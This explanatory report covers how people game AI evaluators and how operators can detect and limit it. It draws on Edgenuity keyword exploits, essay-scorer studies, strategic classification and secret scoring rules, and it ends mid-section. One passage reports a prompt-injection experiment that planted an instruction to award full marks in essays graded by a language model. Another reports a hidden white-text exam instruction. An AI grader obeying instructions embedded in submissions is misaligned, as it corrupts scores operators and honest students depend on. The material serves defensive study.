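# How people coach each other to satisfy an AI evaluator, and how to detect and limit it

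## AI evaluators and the people who learn to satisfy them

An AI evaluator is a model that scores, ranks or filters what people submit, such as essays, job applications, product listings, posts and research papers. The people and firms whose work it scores, the evaluated parties, have a reason to find out what it rewards, and those who find out often tell others. Coaching means passing on this advice, free or for money. Some coaching improves the work, but some only raises the score, which makes the score less reliable for the people who use it.

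The Verge's *These students figured out their tests were graded by AI* (2020) describes an early case. A 12-year-old in Los Angeles got 50 out of 100 for his first history assignment on Edgenuity, an online learning platform. The mark arrived less than a second after he submitted his answers, too fast for a teacher to have read them. His mother, Dana Simmons, a history professor, watched him complete more assignments, looked at the correct answers the platform displayed at the end, and guessed that the software was matching keywords. From then on he answered each short-answer question with two long sentences and a string of loosely relevant words, and he began to get 100 on every assignment. When asked how Constantinople's location had helped it grow rich, he wrote two sensible sentences about seas and trade routes and then added "Profit Diversity Spain Gaul China India Africa", in the version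 that Curmudgucation's *A Seventh Grader Kicks Edgenuity's Dumb Robograding Butt* (2020) relayed from a public radio report.

Simmons had guessed well. According to Edgenuity's online help centre, answers to some questions earned 0% if they contained no keywords and 100% if they contained at least one, while answers to others earned a percentage that depended on how many keywords they contained. Two students at other high schools had noticed too. They told The Verge that they often pasted the question into the answer box, and one had done so for a whole semester and got full credit "pretty much every time".

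More than 20,000 schools used the platform, including 20 of the 25 largest US school districts. There is good evidence that the exploit worked and that people at several schools found it, but very little evidence of how many pupils used it. The reporter spoke to eight students, and a developer familiar with the platform said short answers made up less than 5% of the course content.

### The parts of an evaluation

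Four things were in play in that history class, and they recur wherever someone uses an AI evaluator:

- The quality to be measured. Here, how well the pupil understood Byzantine trade.
- The features the evaluator takes in. Edgenuity's grader received the typed words and, on these questions, apparently used only the keywords among them.
- The score, which a fixed rule computed from those features.
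- The decision that hangs on the score. The marks fed into course grades, and one student said that he would not have passed Algebra 2 without the exploit.

An exploit is a change to a submission that raises the score without raising the quality. The boy's string of place names was an exploit. If he had gone back to the lesson video and worked out why merchants passed through the city, his understanding and his score might both have risen, and that would have been improvement. Specialists in educational testing call the features that exploits work on construct-irrelevant factors. Walsh and Ivan (2026), in *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, define these as features of a response that are unrelated to the thing assessed (the "construct"). Which features are irrelevant depends on the test. Spelling matters in a language exam, but it should not affect the score on Walsh and Ivan's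 test, which asks students how they would handle situations such as a quarrel between the leaders of a group project.

A score can also be wrong when nobody is gaming it. Language models tend to give students' essays higher marks than humans do (Times Higher Education, *AI tends to mark students’ essays higher than humans*, 2026). If the excess is about the same for everyone, an operator can subtract it. An exploit is harder to correct for because it raises scores only for people who know about it. Simmons, for example, told The Verge that her son was getting top grades because his parents had graduate degrees and an interest in technology.

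The general principle is Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) recounts that the economist Charles Goodhart proposed the idea in 1975, after monetary statistics broke down once central banks had adopted them as targets, and that the popular wording is Strathern's, from 1997. Goodhart returned to the idea in *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023), which models people who alter their features, at some loss to themselves, because a prediction model will judge them. Strategic classification, the theory of choosing a scoring rule when the people scored will respond to it, starts from the same situation.

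How much a bad score matters depends on whether anyone reviews it before a decision is made. Edgenuity said its algorithm should only give teachers "scoring guidance". Teachers could override a mark, but Simmons and most of the students in The Verge's report had never seen a teacher do it, so in practice the algorithm's score was the final mark.

In Estonia's national school-leaving exam, by contrast, two experts mark each upper-secondary essay, and a third steps in if their scores differ by more than 30%. Karjus, Allkivi and colleagues (2026) tested language models as graders for this kind of exam in *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP*. They read the EU's AI Act as ruling out high-stakes marking without meaningful human control. One arrangement they suggest pairs a human rater with a machine and sends large disagreements to a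 moderator. An exploit that fooled only the machine would then tend to show up as a disagreement.

### What each kind of evaluator can be made to reward

The simplest kind of AI evaluator is a keyword matcher, which checks an answer for words chosen by the question's author. Some products check a little more. In assessmentQ, an exam platform, the author can require linked keywords to appear within a certain distance of each other, and a keyword after "not" or "no" earns nothing (assessmentQ, *Managing keywords and negations*). These checks catch honest wrong answers, such as a claim that a city was not a trading port. They would probably do little against a bare list of keywords, which are already close together and not negated. The platform also shows the matches to a human grader, who can recognize such a list.

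Developers of a trained scoring model collect essays that humans have already marked and fit the model to predict those marks from the text. The model will pick up anything that goes along with high marks, whether or not it is the reason for them. Length is the standard example. In both tasks examined in *Are Large Language Models Good Essay Graders?* (2024), human marks rose strongly with essay length, perhaps because stronger students write more. A model fitted to such marks learns to give credit for length, which students can then earn by padding their essays.

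Cruder changes have also worked. Walsh and Ivan cite an experiment by Ravindran and Choi in which appending a second copy of the whole response raised the predicted score by an average of 0.93 on a scale from 1 to 6. *Evaluation Toolkit For Robustness Testing Of Automatic Essay Scoring Systems* (2020) found that modifying as much as 25% of an essay with off-topic content did not lower the score it received from trained scorers. Critics had already been testing such systems for years. *My Teacher Thinks The World Is Flat!* (2020) describes a program by Perelman and colleagues that takes five keywords and produces meaningless text in difficult, obscure language.

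A language-model judge receives the marking criteria (the rubric) and the submission as text and writes out a mark. It can do this without being fitted to past marks, so its marks need not correlate with length as past marks do, though they still can. In the 2024 comparison of essay graders, ChatGPT's marks correlated only weakly with length (between 0 and 0.20), while those of Llama, Meta's open model, correlated moderately (mostly between 0.42 and 0.66).

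Walsh and Ivan tested a hybrid in which models from OpenAI's GPT-5 family rate features of each answer, and a regression fitted to human ratings combines the feature ratings into a score from 1 to 5. They added text to each of 545 real answers and scored them again.

| Text added to each answer | Mean length in words | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.0 | 3.11 |
| A second copy of the answer | 107.4 | 2.82 |
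| A sentence naming the skill tested | 61.6 | 3.09 |
| A restatement of the scenario | 95.7 | 3.12 |
| One memorised, formulaic sentence | 66.0 | 3.28 |

Repetition, which had raised scores substantially with the older scorer, now lowered them. Restating the scenario, which is similar to pasting in the question, didn't raise scores. Only the stock sentence did, by about a sixth of a standard deviation. The study tested one system and one stock sentence, and both researchers work for the company that administers the test, so the result needs repeating elsewhere.

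In their test of off-topic answers, the average score fell from 3.11 to 1.69 when they attached answers to questions about a different skill, but only to 2.38 when the new question concerned the same skill. An answer that shows the right behaviour apparently keeps some of its credit even if it ignores the situation described, which is presumably why people would bother to learn a template, a memorised text with gaps to fill in for the question asked.

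Language-model judges, unlike the older kinds, are also vulnerable to prompt injection, in which text placed in a submission steers the model that reads it. Karjus and colleagues added a one-sentence instruction to award full marks to 100 essays by Estonian ninth-graders and had GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, grade them. Scores rose by an average of 6.43 points on a 27-point scale, with gains ranging from 2 to 16 points. The grading prompt had no protection against injection, so these figures apply to an operator who takes no precautions. The researchers expect that a human check would catch most such insertions, and they note that the prompt can tell the model to ignore commands inside the essay.

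A second experiment from the same study points to a problem that is harder to fix with a filter. The researchers gave GPT-4.1 the exam task and a summary of the public marking criteria and had it write 20 essays. Nineteen got the full 27 points and the other got 26, while the real students averaged 18.2 under the same grader. GPT-4.1 also marked the essays, so it may simply favour its own prose. Karjus and colleagues think the result suggests that the rubric describes features a generative model can reliably produce, and they point out that students could in principle aim at the same criteria. Something similar can happen with reward models, which AI developers train to predict human preference and then use to score another model's answers.

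### Copying, coaching and common plans

People who adapt to an evaluator can coordinate to different degrees. The loosest form is copying what worked for somebody else. In June 2019, a user of a consumer review site asked how Edgenuity marked short answers and whether length mattered. The thread is preserved as SmartCustomer's *How does it automatically grade the short answer questions?* (2019). In April 2020, more than four months before The Verge's report, a reply explained that the grader looked for keywords. Another reply that December said that pasting in the question sometimes worked. This kind of sharing involved no payment, and the people didn't need to have met. The advice was also uneven. The April reply warned that a "bad keyword" would make a right answer count as wrong, but the scoring rules that The Verge reported don't include this.

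Users are more closely linked when they follow a coach or seller, because one source supplies many of them and has a commercial reason to keep its method working. The Star's *Student cheating is becoming impossible to detect in an AI era* (2026) reports that companies large and small use social media to promote tools for tricking teachers and AI detectors. These detectors are also AI evaluators, although they filter work rather than score it. *AI cheating tools are winning. Detection isn't the point* (Constantin, 2026) describes two kinds of tool that it says now beat the detectors. "Humanisers" rework machine-written text so that it passes as a person's, and "autotypers" type out finished text as if someone were composing it.

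In the most coordinated form, people act together on a common plan. The Edgenuity reporting describes no such case, but one is easy to imagine. Suppose a vendor regularly retrains its grader on answers that teachers have left at full marks, and all the pupils in a district agree to end their good history answers with the same irrelevant word. After the next round of training, the grader may give credit for the word itself. A pupil who tried this alone would achieve nothing, because one answer in a large training set hardly changes the model. A group that coordinates changes to its data to influence a model is called a collective, and what it can achieve depends on its size in a way that copying does not.

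### Why groups do more damage, and why they leave a trace

A pupil who games the grader alone causes some wrong marks. A group is more dangerous, first because it pools its trials. Suppose, for illustration, that each change a pupil tries has a 1% chance of being an exploit. A pupil with 20 graded answers in a term then has about an 18% chance of finding one (1 − 0.99^20). Ten pupils who compare notes have 200 tries, and about an 87% chance that at least one succeeds. Friends who all try the same thing will do worse, but members of even a small group are much more likely to learn of an exploit than they would be alone. Edgenuity made trials unusually easy because pupils got their mark at once, followed by the correct answers. On a retake, as Curmudgucation notes from reporting by Slate, pupils met mostly the same questions, so what one of them learned was likely to be useful to the next.

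Sharing also spreads the effort of finding an exploit over everyone who uses it. It took a history professor several assignments to work out how the grader behaved. Another student in The Verge's report searched the web, where he could find the expected keywords or sample answers "nine times out of ten". A coach with a thousand clients can therefore have good reason to look for an exploit that no single applicant would think worth the trouble.

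A human teacher's weaknesses as a grader help only that teacher's own pupils. When thousands of schools use the same AI grader, an exploit that works in one school will probably work in the rest, and it keeps working until the vendor changes the rule it exploits.

People who repeat an exploit hand in work that is similar where independent work should differ. One history answer that trails off into a list of place names may only look odd, but if several hundred contain the same list, an operator who holds all the submissions can search for the pattern.

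A classroom trap shows how obvious such a pattern can be, although the students in it shared a tool and had no coach. The Korean news report *시험지에 '이 방법'으로 함정 숨겨놨더니⋯AI 쓴 학생 줄줄이 적발* (설, 2026) describes how Jason Gibson, a historian at Alcorn State University in Mississippi, hid an instruction to mention Madagascar in white text inside an exam question on the Industrial Revolution. Anyone who pasted the question into a chatbot would also paste the instruction. The word appeared in the answers of 32 of 35 students. Gibson gave those answers no marks and invited appeals. Two students appealed, and one won after showing how the hidden text appeared on a device in dark mode. A match is strong evidence that submissions have a common source, but weaker evidence about what any one person did.

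With some effort, users can make the trace harder to detect. The student who found keyword lists online used only three of the terms in each answer and accepted a lower mark, reasoning that "any good cheater doesn't aim for a perfect score".

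## Deciding which changes in behaviour count as gaming

The list of place names in the Edgenuity answers was easy to classify, but much of what people do to satisfy an evaluator is harder. If an operator counts exploits before defining what qualifies as one, the total will depend on who does the counting. In *Maintaining test integrity through integration of human judgement and AI systems*, Hughes and Clesham (2024) report that two raters independently judged whether the writers of 2,000 essays had gamed the task on PTE Academic, an English test from the education company Pearson. The raters agreed on 1,530 essays (76.5%). In *Automatic Detection of Inauthentic Templated Responses in English Language Assessments*, Samant, Becker and colleagues (2025) report that raters agreed on 77% of 4,000 responses to Pearson's test, where chance alone would have produced about 59% agreement.

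### A tester's definition and a causal one

Hughes and Clesham define gaming as using response strategies that are unrelated to the ability being tested and that "misrepresent or obscure" it. They treat gaming as a spectrum and avoid the word "cheating" because intent varies so much. Some test takers who are asked to repeat a sentence repeat only part of it, because a coach told them that a full answer creates more chances for error. Others speak robotically or put on a British accent because they believe the scoring software gives higher scores for it. Hughes and Clesham count all of this as gaming, whether or not it raises scores.

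In *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019) distinguish gaming from improvement by the result of the change. In their example, a software company screens job applicants with a classifier that considers open-source contributions. An applicant with features x picks the change a that maximises f(x + a) − c(a; x), which is her score after the change minus the effort or expense of making it. Y is her actual skill as an engineer. The change is improvement if it raises Y, and gaming if it changes the score but leaves Y the same.

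Extra open-source work could be improvement or gaming. Writing open-source code may make people better engineers, or good engineers may simply like doing it, in which case an applicant who adds contributions raises their score without gaining skill. The company's past data can look the same either way. Miller and colleagues prove that designing a classifier that incentivises improvement is at least as hard as working out which features cause which, so an operator can't avoid that causal analysis. Intuition is a poor substitute for it, as the evidence Miller and colleagues cite suggests that rewarding punctuality doesn't raise productivity, even though it sounds as though it should.

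According to *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026), classical work assumed that manipulation changes features but not the true label. This avoided the question of which changes count as gaming, but *Discovering Optimal Scoring Mechanisms in Causal Strategic Prediction* (2023) points out that the assumption is safe only if none of the features causes the outcome.

For a whole scoring rule f, Miller and colleagues define the improvement it incentivises as

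I(f) = E[Y after people respond to f] − E[Y before they respond]

and they call the rule one that incentivises gaming whenever I(f) is not above zero. This is an average, so it can hide a lot. Suppose 30 of 100 applicants take a course that adds 10 points of skill and the other 70 only polish their CVs. I(f) is then +3, and the rule counts as incentivising improvement although most people gamed it. A rule that nobody reacts to has I(f) = 0 and counts, oddly, as incentivising gaming. To judge a particular behaviour, an operator needs the individual version, which makes the same comparison for people who start with the same features.

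### Where the definitions disagree

The definitions differ on bad advice. A test taker who fakes an accent without raising his score is gaming by Hughes and Clesham's definition. By the causal definition, he has neither gamed the test nor improved, since his score and his English both stayed the same. Someone who only wants to measure the error in the scores can ignore him. Pearson can't quite do that, because it also worries about how the test affects what candidates spend their time learning, which testers call "washback".

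The disagreement about honest presentation matters more. Suppose a nurse has run a ward at night for six years, but a screening model misses this because her CV uses a different hospital's job title. She rewrites the line in the advertisement's words, and her score goes up. The causal definition counts this as gaming because the edit didn't make her a better nurse. But she has misrepresented nothing, and her old score understated her experience. Hughes and Clesham's definition correctly treats her edit as legitimate.

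A change like hers is better called a correction, because it raises a score that was too low for the person's real quality. An operator who counts corrections as exploits will overstate the damage and may punish people for the evaluator's reading errors. Once the operator excludes corrections, the causal definition is the easier one to measure against, because it doesn't require guessing what a test taker intended.

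### Five hard cases

**Tailoring a CV to the advertisement** can mean anything from the nurse's correction to plain lying. An applicant who copies the advertised list of skills without having them is gaming by either definition. Most tailoring falls between these extremes, such as calling a weekend course "experience". A workable test is whether the applicant could defend the claim to someone who knows the job.

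Whether a cover letter written by a language model counts as gaming depends on what the employer wants the letter for. Samant and colleagues call a text authentic if the test taker wrote it on their own, and inauthentic if they produced it from other resources with little use of their own skill. That distinction is enough to decide the question in a language exam. If a warehouse wants the letter only for facts about experience and availability, a machine-written letter with true facts misrepresents very little. For a writing job, it misrepresents the applicant's writing ability, unless the job allows the same tools. An employer who hasn't decided what the letter is for has no basis for calling it gaming, though letters may still stop helping the employer tell applicants apart once everybody uses a model.

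Hughes and Clesham expect some stock phrases in any argumentative essay, and think an essay without any linking phrases would be worse. Pearson's raters normally adjust a score for gaming only if a significant proportion of the response is memorised text and the rest neither answers the prompt adequately nor makes a good-faith attempt to. They therefore would not normally adjust the score of a candidate who recites a memorised opening and then argues the point herself. By the causal definition, the opening is still gaming if it raises the score, as the stock sentence did in Walsh and Ivan's experiment.

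*On classification of strategic agents who can both game and improve* (Ahmadi, Beyhaghi and colleagues, 2022) models such mixtures by computing a person's true standing with the gaming changes undone and the improvements kept. For an essay, that would mean marking what is left after removing the memorised passage. Raters must first recognise the passage, and Samant and colleagues found that they often give a template the benefit of the doubt until they have seen nearly the same words several times.

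**Hidden keywords.** Text that a machine reads but a human reviewer can't see is the easiest of the five cases to call gaming when the applicant lacks the skills it names. The case is harder when the applicant has those skills, because the score may then be moving in the right direction. Neither definition mentions concealment, but an operator has good reason to forbid it, because the reviewer and the model are then judging different documents and the reviewer can't check the model's work. A ban would still let the nurse make her correction in visible text. If the model ignores the hidden words, they aren't gaming under the causal definition, but the attempt is still some evidence about the applicant.

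*Strategic Classification* (2015) describes gaming as the use of methods that are "not dishonest or against the rules" but give an unintended advantage. When people follow a published rubric to the letter, the advantage they gain is hard to call unintended, because the operator wrote it into the rubric. Whether they improve by following it depends on the rubric. Ahmadi and colleagues imagine a school that offers several routes to a diploma, where every student takes the easiest one open to them. The number of graduates who are really qualified then depends on which routes the school offers.

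They also give a condition for when an operator can safely use the true standard as its scoring rule. Let a_j be the weight of feature j in that standard and c_j the cost of raising it by one unit. People put their effort into the feature with the largest a_j/c_j. If raising that feature improves the person or the work, the true standard is the best rule available. If people can fake the feature, they will, and the operator has to change the rule.

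Coaches can also start giving advice that makes essays better. After Pearson introduced its template detector, Samant and colleagues saw more online videos telling test takers to write on the topic and avoid grammatical errors.

### People adapt without a coach

Uncoached behaviour is not a clean baseline, because people change what they do as soon as they hear that an AI will assess them. *AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) reports 12 studies with 13,342 participants in total. In one, 513 people imagined applying to a fictitious college and learned that either an AI or a person would assess how they approached a task. Those expecting an AI described their approach as more analytical (6.00 against 5.59 on a 7-point scale, d = 0.44) and less intuitive (4.20 against 4.82).

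The effect was smaller in the field. Goergen and colleagues advertised two event-planning jobs on the freelancing site Upwork, identical except that one had an AI assessor, and 278 applicants rated themselves from intuitive (1) to analytical (7). Their average rating was 4.41 for the job with the AI assessor and 4.02 for the other (d = 0.25), though the researchers could not guarantee random assignment.

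Another of the studies included people who described themselves without being assessed. They averaged 5.42 on the analytical scale, compared with 5.60 for people facing a human assessor and 5.85 for people facing an AI. So candidates also slant their answers for humans, but less. Goergen and colleagues calculate that if an employer accepted everyone who scored above 6, 27% of participants would get the job under AI assessment but not under human assessment. Part of that 27% is probably ordinary variation between two sittings, and the researchers chose the cut-off themselves.

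Without being coached, people presented themselves as more analytical to an AI evaluator because they expected it to prefer analytical types. In a study of 2,321 people, Goergen and colleagues asked some participants to write down why their expectations about the algorithm might be wrong, and the effect disappeared. Telling applicants that a human makes the final decision reduced the effect but did not remove it.

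This is probably gaming by Hughes and Clesham's definition, if the answers people give when they aren't being assessed are the truthful ones. We can't tell whether it is gaming by the causal definition, because the published results cover how people described themselves but not the scores they received. The applicants' belief about AI may also be false, in which case they are doing the same thing as the man with the fake accent.

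Exaggeration is a clearer case of gaming. In *From Opacity to Transparency*, Lakhiwal, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied one-way video interviews, in which applicants record answers to set questions. They randomly assigned 466 participants to be told that their evaluator would be a human, an AI, or an AI whose criteria were explained to them. Participants then reported how much they had invented accomplishments or claimed other people's experiences as their own. Those facing the unexplained AI scored 0.45 points higher on this 7-point scale than those facing a human. The difference disappeared when the AI's criteria were explained. Raising the performance bonus from $4 to $12 did not change this pattern.

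Lakhiwal and colleagues repeated this with 398 online workers who were applying for a real writing job that paid $50 for two hours. The unexplained AI again raised reported deception, by 0.42 points over a human evaluator. Most people admitted to little or no deception, and the overall average was 1.51 out of 7. Self-reports of lying may be unreliable, but outside evaluators who compared each interview with a sample of the applicant's writing also saw more embellishment in the unexplained-AI group (3.55 against 2.92).

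The machine's scores and the human ratings moved in opposite directions, as they would if people were gaming the AI. In the first experiment, the interview platform's "affinity" score, which a neural network computes from facial expressions, averaged 61.4 out of 100 for people facing the unexplained AI and 56.8 for people facing a human. In the job study, human evaluators rated the unexplained-AI group's performance 0.41 standard deviations lower. However, people exaggerated in their words, and the affinity score is based on their faces, so the exaggeration may not be what raised the score.

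Not every AI interview has this effect. Suen and Hung (2024), in *Revealing the influence of AI and its interfaces on job candidates*, collected self-reports from real applicants under different interview interfaces and found that the interface could raise or lower honest and deceptive self-presentation. An operator therefore has to measure its own baseline before blaming coaches for a change.

### Sharing the rules as self-defence

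Some people would reject the operator's right to decide what counts as gaming. They might argue that applicants don't owe an unrehearsed face to an employer that scores their facial expressions, because they can seldom refuse. Lakhiwal says in Melancon (2026), *Companies are screening job candidates with AI. Does it work?*, that someone applying to their dream company can't really say no to an AI interview and doesn't know how it works. Participants in his study defended embellishment as necessary in an unpredictable process.

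On this view, telling others what the evaluator rewards is self-defence. It also spreads an advantage that some people already have, as the free post about Edgenuity's keywords did. Accurate advice would also help the test takers who are faking accents. Miller and colleagues accept part of the argument. They note that "gaming" usually means whatever the system's operator thinks is bad, and they cite Burrell and colleagues, who argue that people can have a legitimate claim to some control over the rule used to judge them.

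When a coached applicant wins a place through an exploit, an uncoached applicant who had no part in designing the evaluator loses it. Free advice closes the gap only for the people it reaches, and people with few contacts and little time to search probably get it last.

Whether coaching counts as gaming seems to depend on what people share. Advice that helps a nurse describe her real experience doesn't take a place from a more deserving applicant. Giving her a sentence to memorise does, and that applicant still loses out even if the evaluator is arbitrary.

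An operator can also remove much of the need for self-defence by telling everyone what its AI evaluates. Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse (2025) recommend this "radical transparency" in *How AI Assessment Tools Affect Job Candidates' Behavior*, and the interview experiments support them. But the explanation in those experiments covered only general criteria, such as keywords, verbal sentiment and teamwork, and left out weights and model answers. The experiments therefore don't show that publishing a full scoring rule would be safe.

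### A test for a new behaviour

An operator who notices a new habit in submissions can take these questions in order:

1. What quality is the score for, and what help may people use? The operator should write the answer down before looking at who is doing the new thing.
2. Does the change move the score? Scoring some submissions with and without it will show this. If the score stays put, people are following bad advice. The operator should tell them so and leave the habit out of the count of exploits.
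3. Does the quality rise as well? The evidence has to come from outside the evaluator, for instance from blind human marks or later performance in the job. *Gaming Helps! Learning from Strategic Interactions in Natural Dynamics* (2020) treats people's changes as a source of exactly this information, for a decision-maker who doesn't yet know which features matter. If the quality rises, the change is improvement.
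4. If the quality stays the same, is the new score closer to the person's real quality than the old one? If it is closer, the change is a correction, and the operator should fix the evaluator so that the next person doesn't need to know about it. If it is further away, the change is gaming. Where the operator's own published criteria asked for it, the criteria need to change before anyone considers a penalty.

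## Estimating what applicants can learn about a secret scoring rule

An operator that keeps its scoring rule secret hopes to stop applicants from gaming it, but every score an applicant receives reveals a little about the rule. Applicants also compare notes, so many of them act on a partly correct guess. Whether secrecy does more harm than publishing the rule depends on how accurate the guesses are and how the operator chose the rule. This section starts with the simpler case, in which the operator publishes the rule.

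### When everyone knows the rule

In *Strategic Classification*, Moritz Hardt and three co-authors treat scoring as a game. They imagine a school that admits students partly on the number of books in their parents' home, because that number goes along with success at school. Parents who know this can buy an attic full of books that nobody reads. The game has three steps:

1. The operator commits to a rule f, which turns a person's features into +1 (accept) or −1 (reject), and publishes it.
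2. Each person, whose true features are x, chooses which features y to submit. Changing x into y costs c(x, y), and both sides know this cost function.
3. The operator applies f to what people submitted. A decision is correct if it matches h(x), the right decision for the person's original features.

A person's best response is

Δ(x) = the y that maximises f(y) − c(x, y)

Going from −1 to +1 is worth 2, so someone who would fail makes the lowest-cost change that passes, as long as its cost is less than 2. Everyone else changes nothing. The operator looks for the rule f that maximizes the probability of a correct decision after people have responded, h(x) = f(Δ(x)). Nobody improves in this model, because h depends only on the original features.

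Suppose an evaluator scores applicants from 0 to 100, and those with a true score of 60 or more deserve acceptance. Applicants find it worthwhile to raise their score by 10 points or less to be accepted. If the operator publishes a bar of 60, everyone with a true score of 50 or more passes, including the unqualified applicants between 50 and 60. If it publishes a bar of 70, everyone with a true score of 60 or more can reach it and nobody below 60 finds it worthwhile to try, so the operator makes no mistakes.

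A robust rule, meaning one designed to stay accurate when people respond to it, raises the passing score by as much as people are willing to inflate their scores. Qualified applicants with true scores between 60 and 70 then have to game the evaluator to get the decision they already deserved, and the error rate doesn't include their effort.

Hardt and his co-authors tried their method on review spam from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, with a cost function that roughly reflected the revenue a spammer loses by changing a message. The method beat a standard classifier even when spammers did only a little gaming and the assumed costs were wrong. They also proved that the best rule can be very hard to compute when the cost function has no convenient structure.

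### When people have to guess

Suppose the operator keeps its bar of 70 secret but still expects people to respond as if they knew it, because it assumes their guesses will be close. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) calls such an operator "optimistic" and shows that even close guesses can do a lot of harm. The table gives the outcome when applicants know the bar, when they think it is 68, and when they think it is 72.

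| True score | Know the bar is 70 | Believe it is 68 | Believe it is 72 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 60 | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| 60 up to 62 | Move to 70, pass | Move to 68, fail | Stay put, fail |
| 62 up to 68 | Move to 70, pass | Move to 68, fail | Move to 72, pass |
| 68 up to 70 | Move to 70, pass | Stay put, fail | Move to 72, pass |
| 70 up to 72 | Stay put, pass | Stay put, pass | Move to 72 needlessly, pass |
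| 72 or more | Stay put, pass | Stay put, pass | Stay put, pass |

If applicants believe the bar is 68, everyone from 60 up to 70 fails although they are qualified. If they believe it is 72, only those from 60 up to 62 fail, because they think the bar is out of reach.

The price of opacity is the accuracy an evaluator loses by keeping its rule secret, compared with publishing it. Ghalme and colleagues write it as

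price of opacity = err(f, f̂) − err(f, f)

where f is the real rule, f̂ is the rule people have inferred, and err(f, f̂) is the share of wrong decisions when people respond to f̂ but the operator applies f. If true scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, the price is 10 percentage points when people believe 68 and 2 points when they believe 72.

The people who believed the bar was 68 were wrong about only 2% of the scale, yet 10% of applicants failed as a result. Applicants who raise their scores stop exactly at the bar they believe in, so they all land between that bar and the real one. A belief of 69.9 would cause as many failures as a belief of 68.

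Ghalme and colleagues prove that, in this model, secrecy never gets anyone accepted whom the published rule would have rejected, and only adds failures. Let E be the share of people who would pass under the published rule but fail under secrecy. Some of them may be unqualified, and failing them corrects a mistake, but their share can't exceed err(f, f), the published rule's total error rate. The price of opacity is therefore at least E − 2 × err(f, f), so secrecy reduces accuracy whenever E is more than twice that error rate.

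The price of opacity can also be negative, meaning that secrecy helps the operator. Suppose the operator had left its bar at 60. If it publishes the bar, the unqualified people between 50 and 60 all get in. If it keeps the bar secret and people believe it is 58, those people all fail, as they should, and the operator gains 10 percentage points. Ghalme and colleagues also found a negative price in one of their simulations. So their case against secrecy applies mainly to operators that have already adjusted their rule for gaming. If an operator just fitted a model to old data and deployed it, secrecy may protect it for as long as the rule stays secret.

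### How much secrecy costs in simulations

Ghalme and colleagues first simulated a population whose true scores followed a bell curve centred on zero, with everyone above zero qualified. People would move up to 2 units, so the robust bar was about 2. Each simulated person saw some number of past cases with their decisions and inferred a bar from them. With only a few cases, the price of opacity was about 0.5. Only half the population was qualified, so nearly every qualified person failed. The price of opacity fell as people saw more cases but levelled off near 0.3 at about 100 cases, by which time the inferred bars were very close to the real one. It may have stopped falling because, as in the worked example, a guess slightly too low does as much harm as one far too low.

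They then used 20,222 loan requests from Prosper, a peer-to-peer lending site. The operator's rule had to predict whether the site had graded a request B or better, using six features that borrowers can partly change, such as available credit and the number of credit inquiries. When simulated borrowers knew the rule, the robust classifier was about as accurate as an ordinary one on unaltered data. When they had to infer the rule from a few cases, it lost about 9 percentage points of accuracy. It still lost about 4 points when each borrower had seen 4,096 cases, far more than most people could collect. At 1,024 cases, most borrowers were changing the right things, but many stopped just short of the boundary.

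These figures probably overstate the harm to real applicants. In the simulated responses, borrowers aimed for the exact boundary they had inferred, but a sensible person who wasn't sure of it would aim a little higher. In the example, if everyone who believed the bar was 68 aimed two points above it, those from 60 up to 68 would land on 70 and pass. Only those from 68 up to 70, who thought they had already passed, would fail. Ghalme and colleagues tested such safety margins on the loan data. The gap closed only when borrowers had seen about 1,000 cases and were willing to spend an extra tenth of what acceptance was worth to them.

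The losses fell mostly on people with little information. Among qualified borrowers who would have got a loan under a published rule, roughly half were turned down when they had seen only a few cases. Ghalme and colleagues used Prosper's former social network to work out whose results each borrower could have seen, counting friends and friends of friends. One borrower would have got the loan with her original application, but nearly everyone she knew had been turned down, so she misjudged the rule, altered her application and was rejected. Another could have qualified with a manageable change but had few connections and wrongly thought it would be too demanding.

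### Groups that see different parts of the rule

Seeing more cases doesn't always help applicants learn the rule, because the cases a person sees mostly come from people like them. *Information Discrepancy in Strategic Learning* (Bechavod, Podimata and colleagues, 2022) models groups whose members learn only from each other. The operator scores people with a weighted sum of their features, and each group estimates the weights from its earlier members' features and scores. A group can learn what a feature is worth only if its members differ in it. If everyone in a circle of friends has a degree, their scores can't reveal how much a degree counts, and Bechavod and colleagues assume that cautious people then treat it as counting for nothing.

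In one of their examples, the operator's weights on three features are 2/3, 2/3 and 1/3. Members of group A differ from one another only in features 1 and 3, so they infer the weights 2/3, 0 and 1/3. Members of group B differ only in features 2 and 3, so they infer 0, 2/3 and 1/3. The features in this model determine true quality, so raising them is a real improvement. If every feature takes the same effort to change, each person changes each feature in proportion to the weight they infer, and quality in each group rises by (2/3)² + (1/3)² = 5/9. If the operator published the weights, both groups would also work on the feature they had been ignoring, and quality would rise by 4/9 + 4/9 + 1/9 = 1. Secrecy therefore prevents nearly half of the possible improvement, though people would have to put in more effort to achieve it.

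A group can even end up worse than it started. In another example, the operator chooses the weights that produce the most improvement overall, including a negative weight on feature 1 because that pushes group A in a useful direction. Group B can see only feature 1, so its members reduce it, but for them this also lowers feature 2, which determines quality. Bechavod and colleagues prove that this can't happen when the effort needed to change features differs between the groups only by a constant factor. They also show that if every group can see the whole rule, the rule that predicts quality most accurately makes no group worse off.

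They simulated the same process on two public datasets, covering Taiwanese credit-card customers and US census records. With equal costs, every group improved, but often by very different amounts. In the census data, the gap in improvement was 0.66 between people from Western countries and everyone else, but only 0.15 between people aged 35 or under and those over 35. The researchers had to guess which people would learn from each other, so the direction of this result is more reliable than its size.

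A coach can compare scores from clients of different backgrounds, who differ in more features, and so learn more of the rule than any one group could work out alone. Public efforts to pool data have the same advantage. Ghalme and colleagues mention OpenSCHUFA, which collected credit data from volunteers to reverse-engineer Germany's secret SCHUFA credit score. An operator that judges how secret its rule is by what a single applicant could learn will underestimate what coached applicants know.

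### Telling people part of the rule

An operator can also truthfully disclose part of its rule. A technology firm might tell candidates that the interview will cover lists and binary trees, and a lender might say that it ignores collateral. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues, 2024) models this with applicants who assign a probability to each rule they think possible. The operator's disclosure rules out some of these possibilities, the applicants update their probabilities, and each then makes the change that maximizes their chance of acceptance minus the cost of the change.

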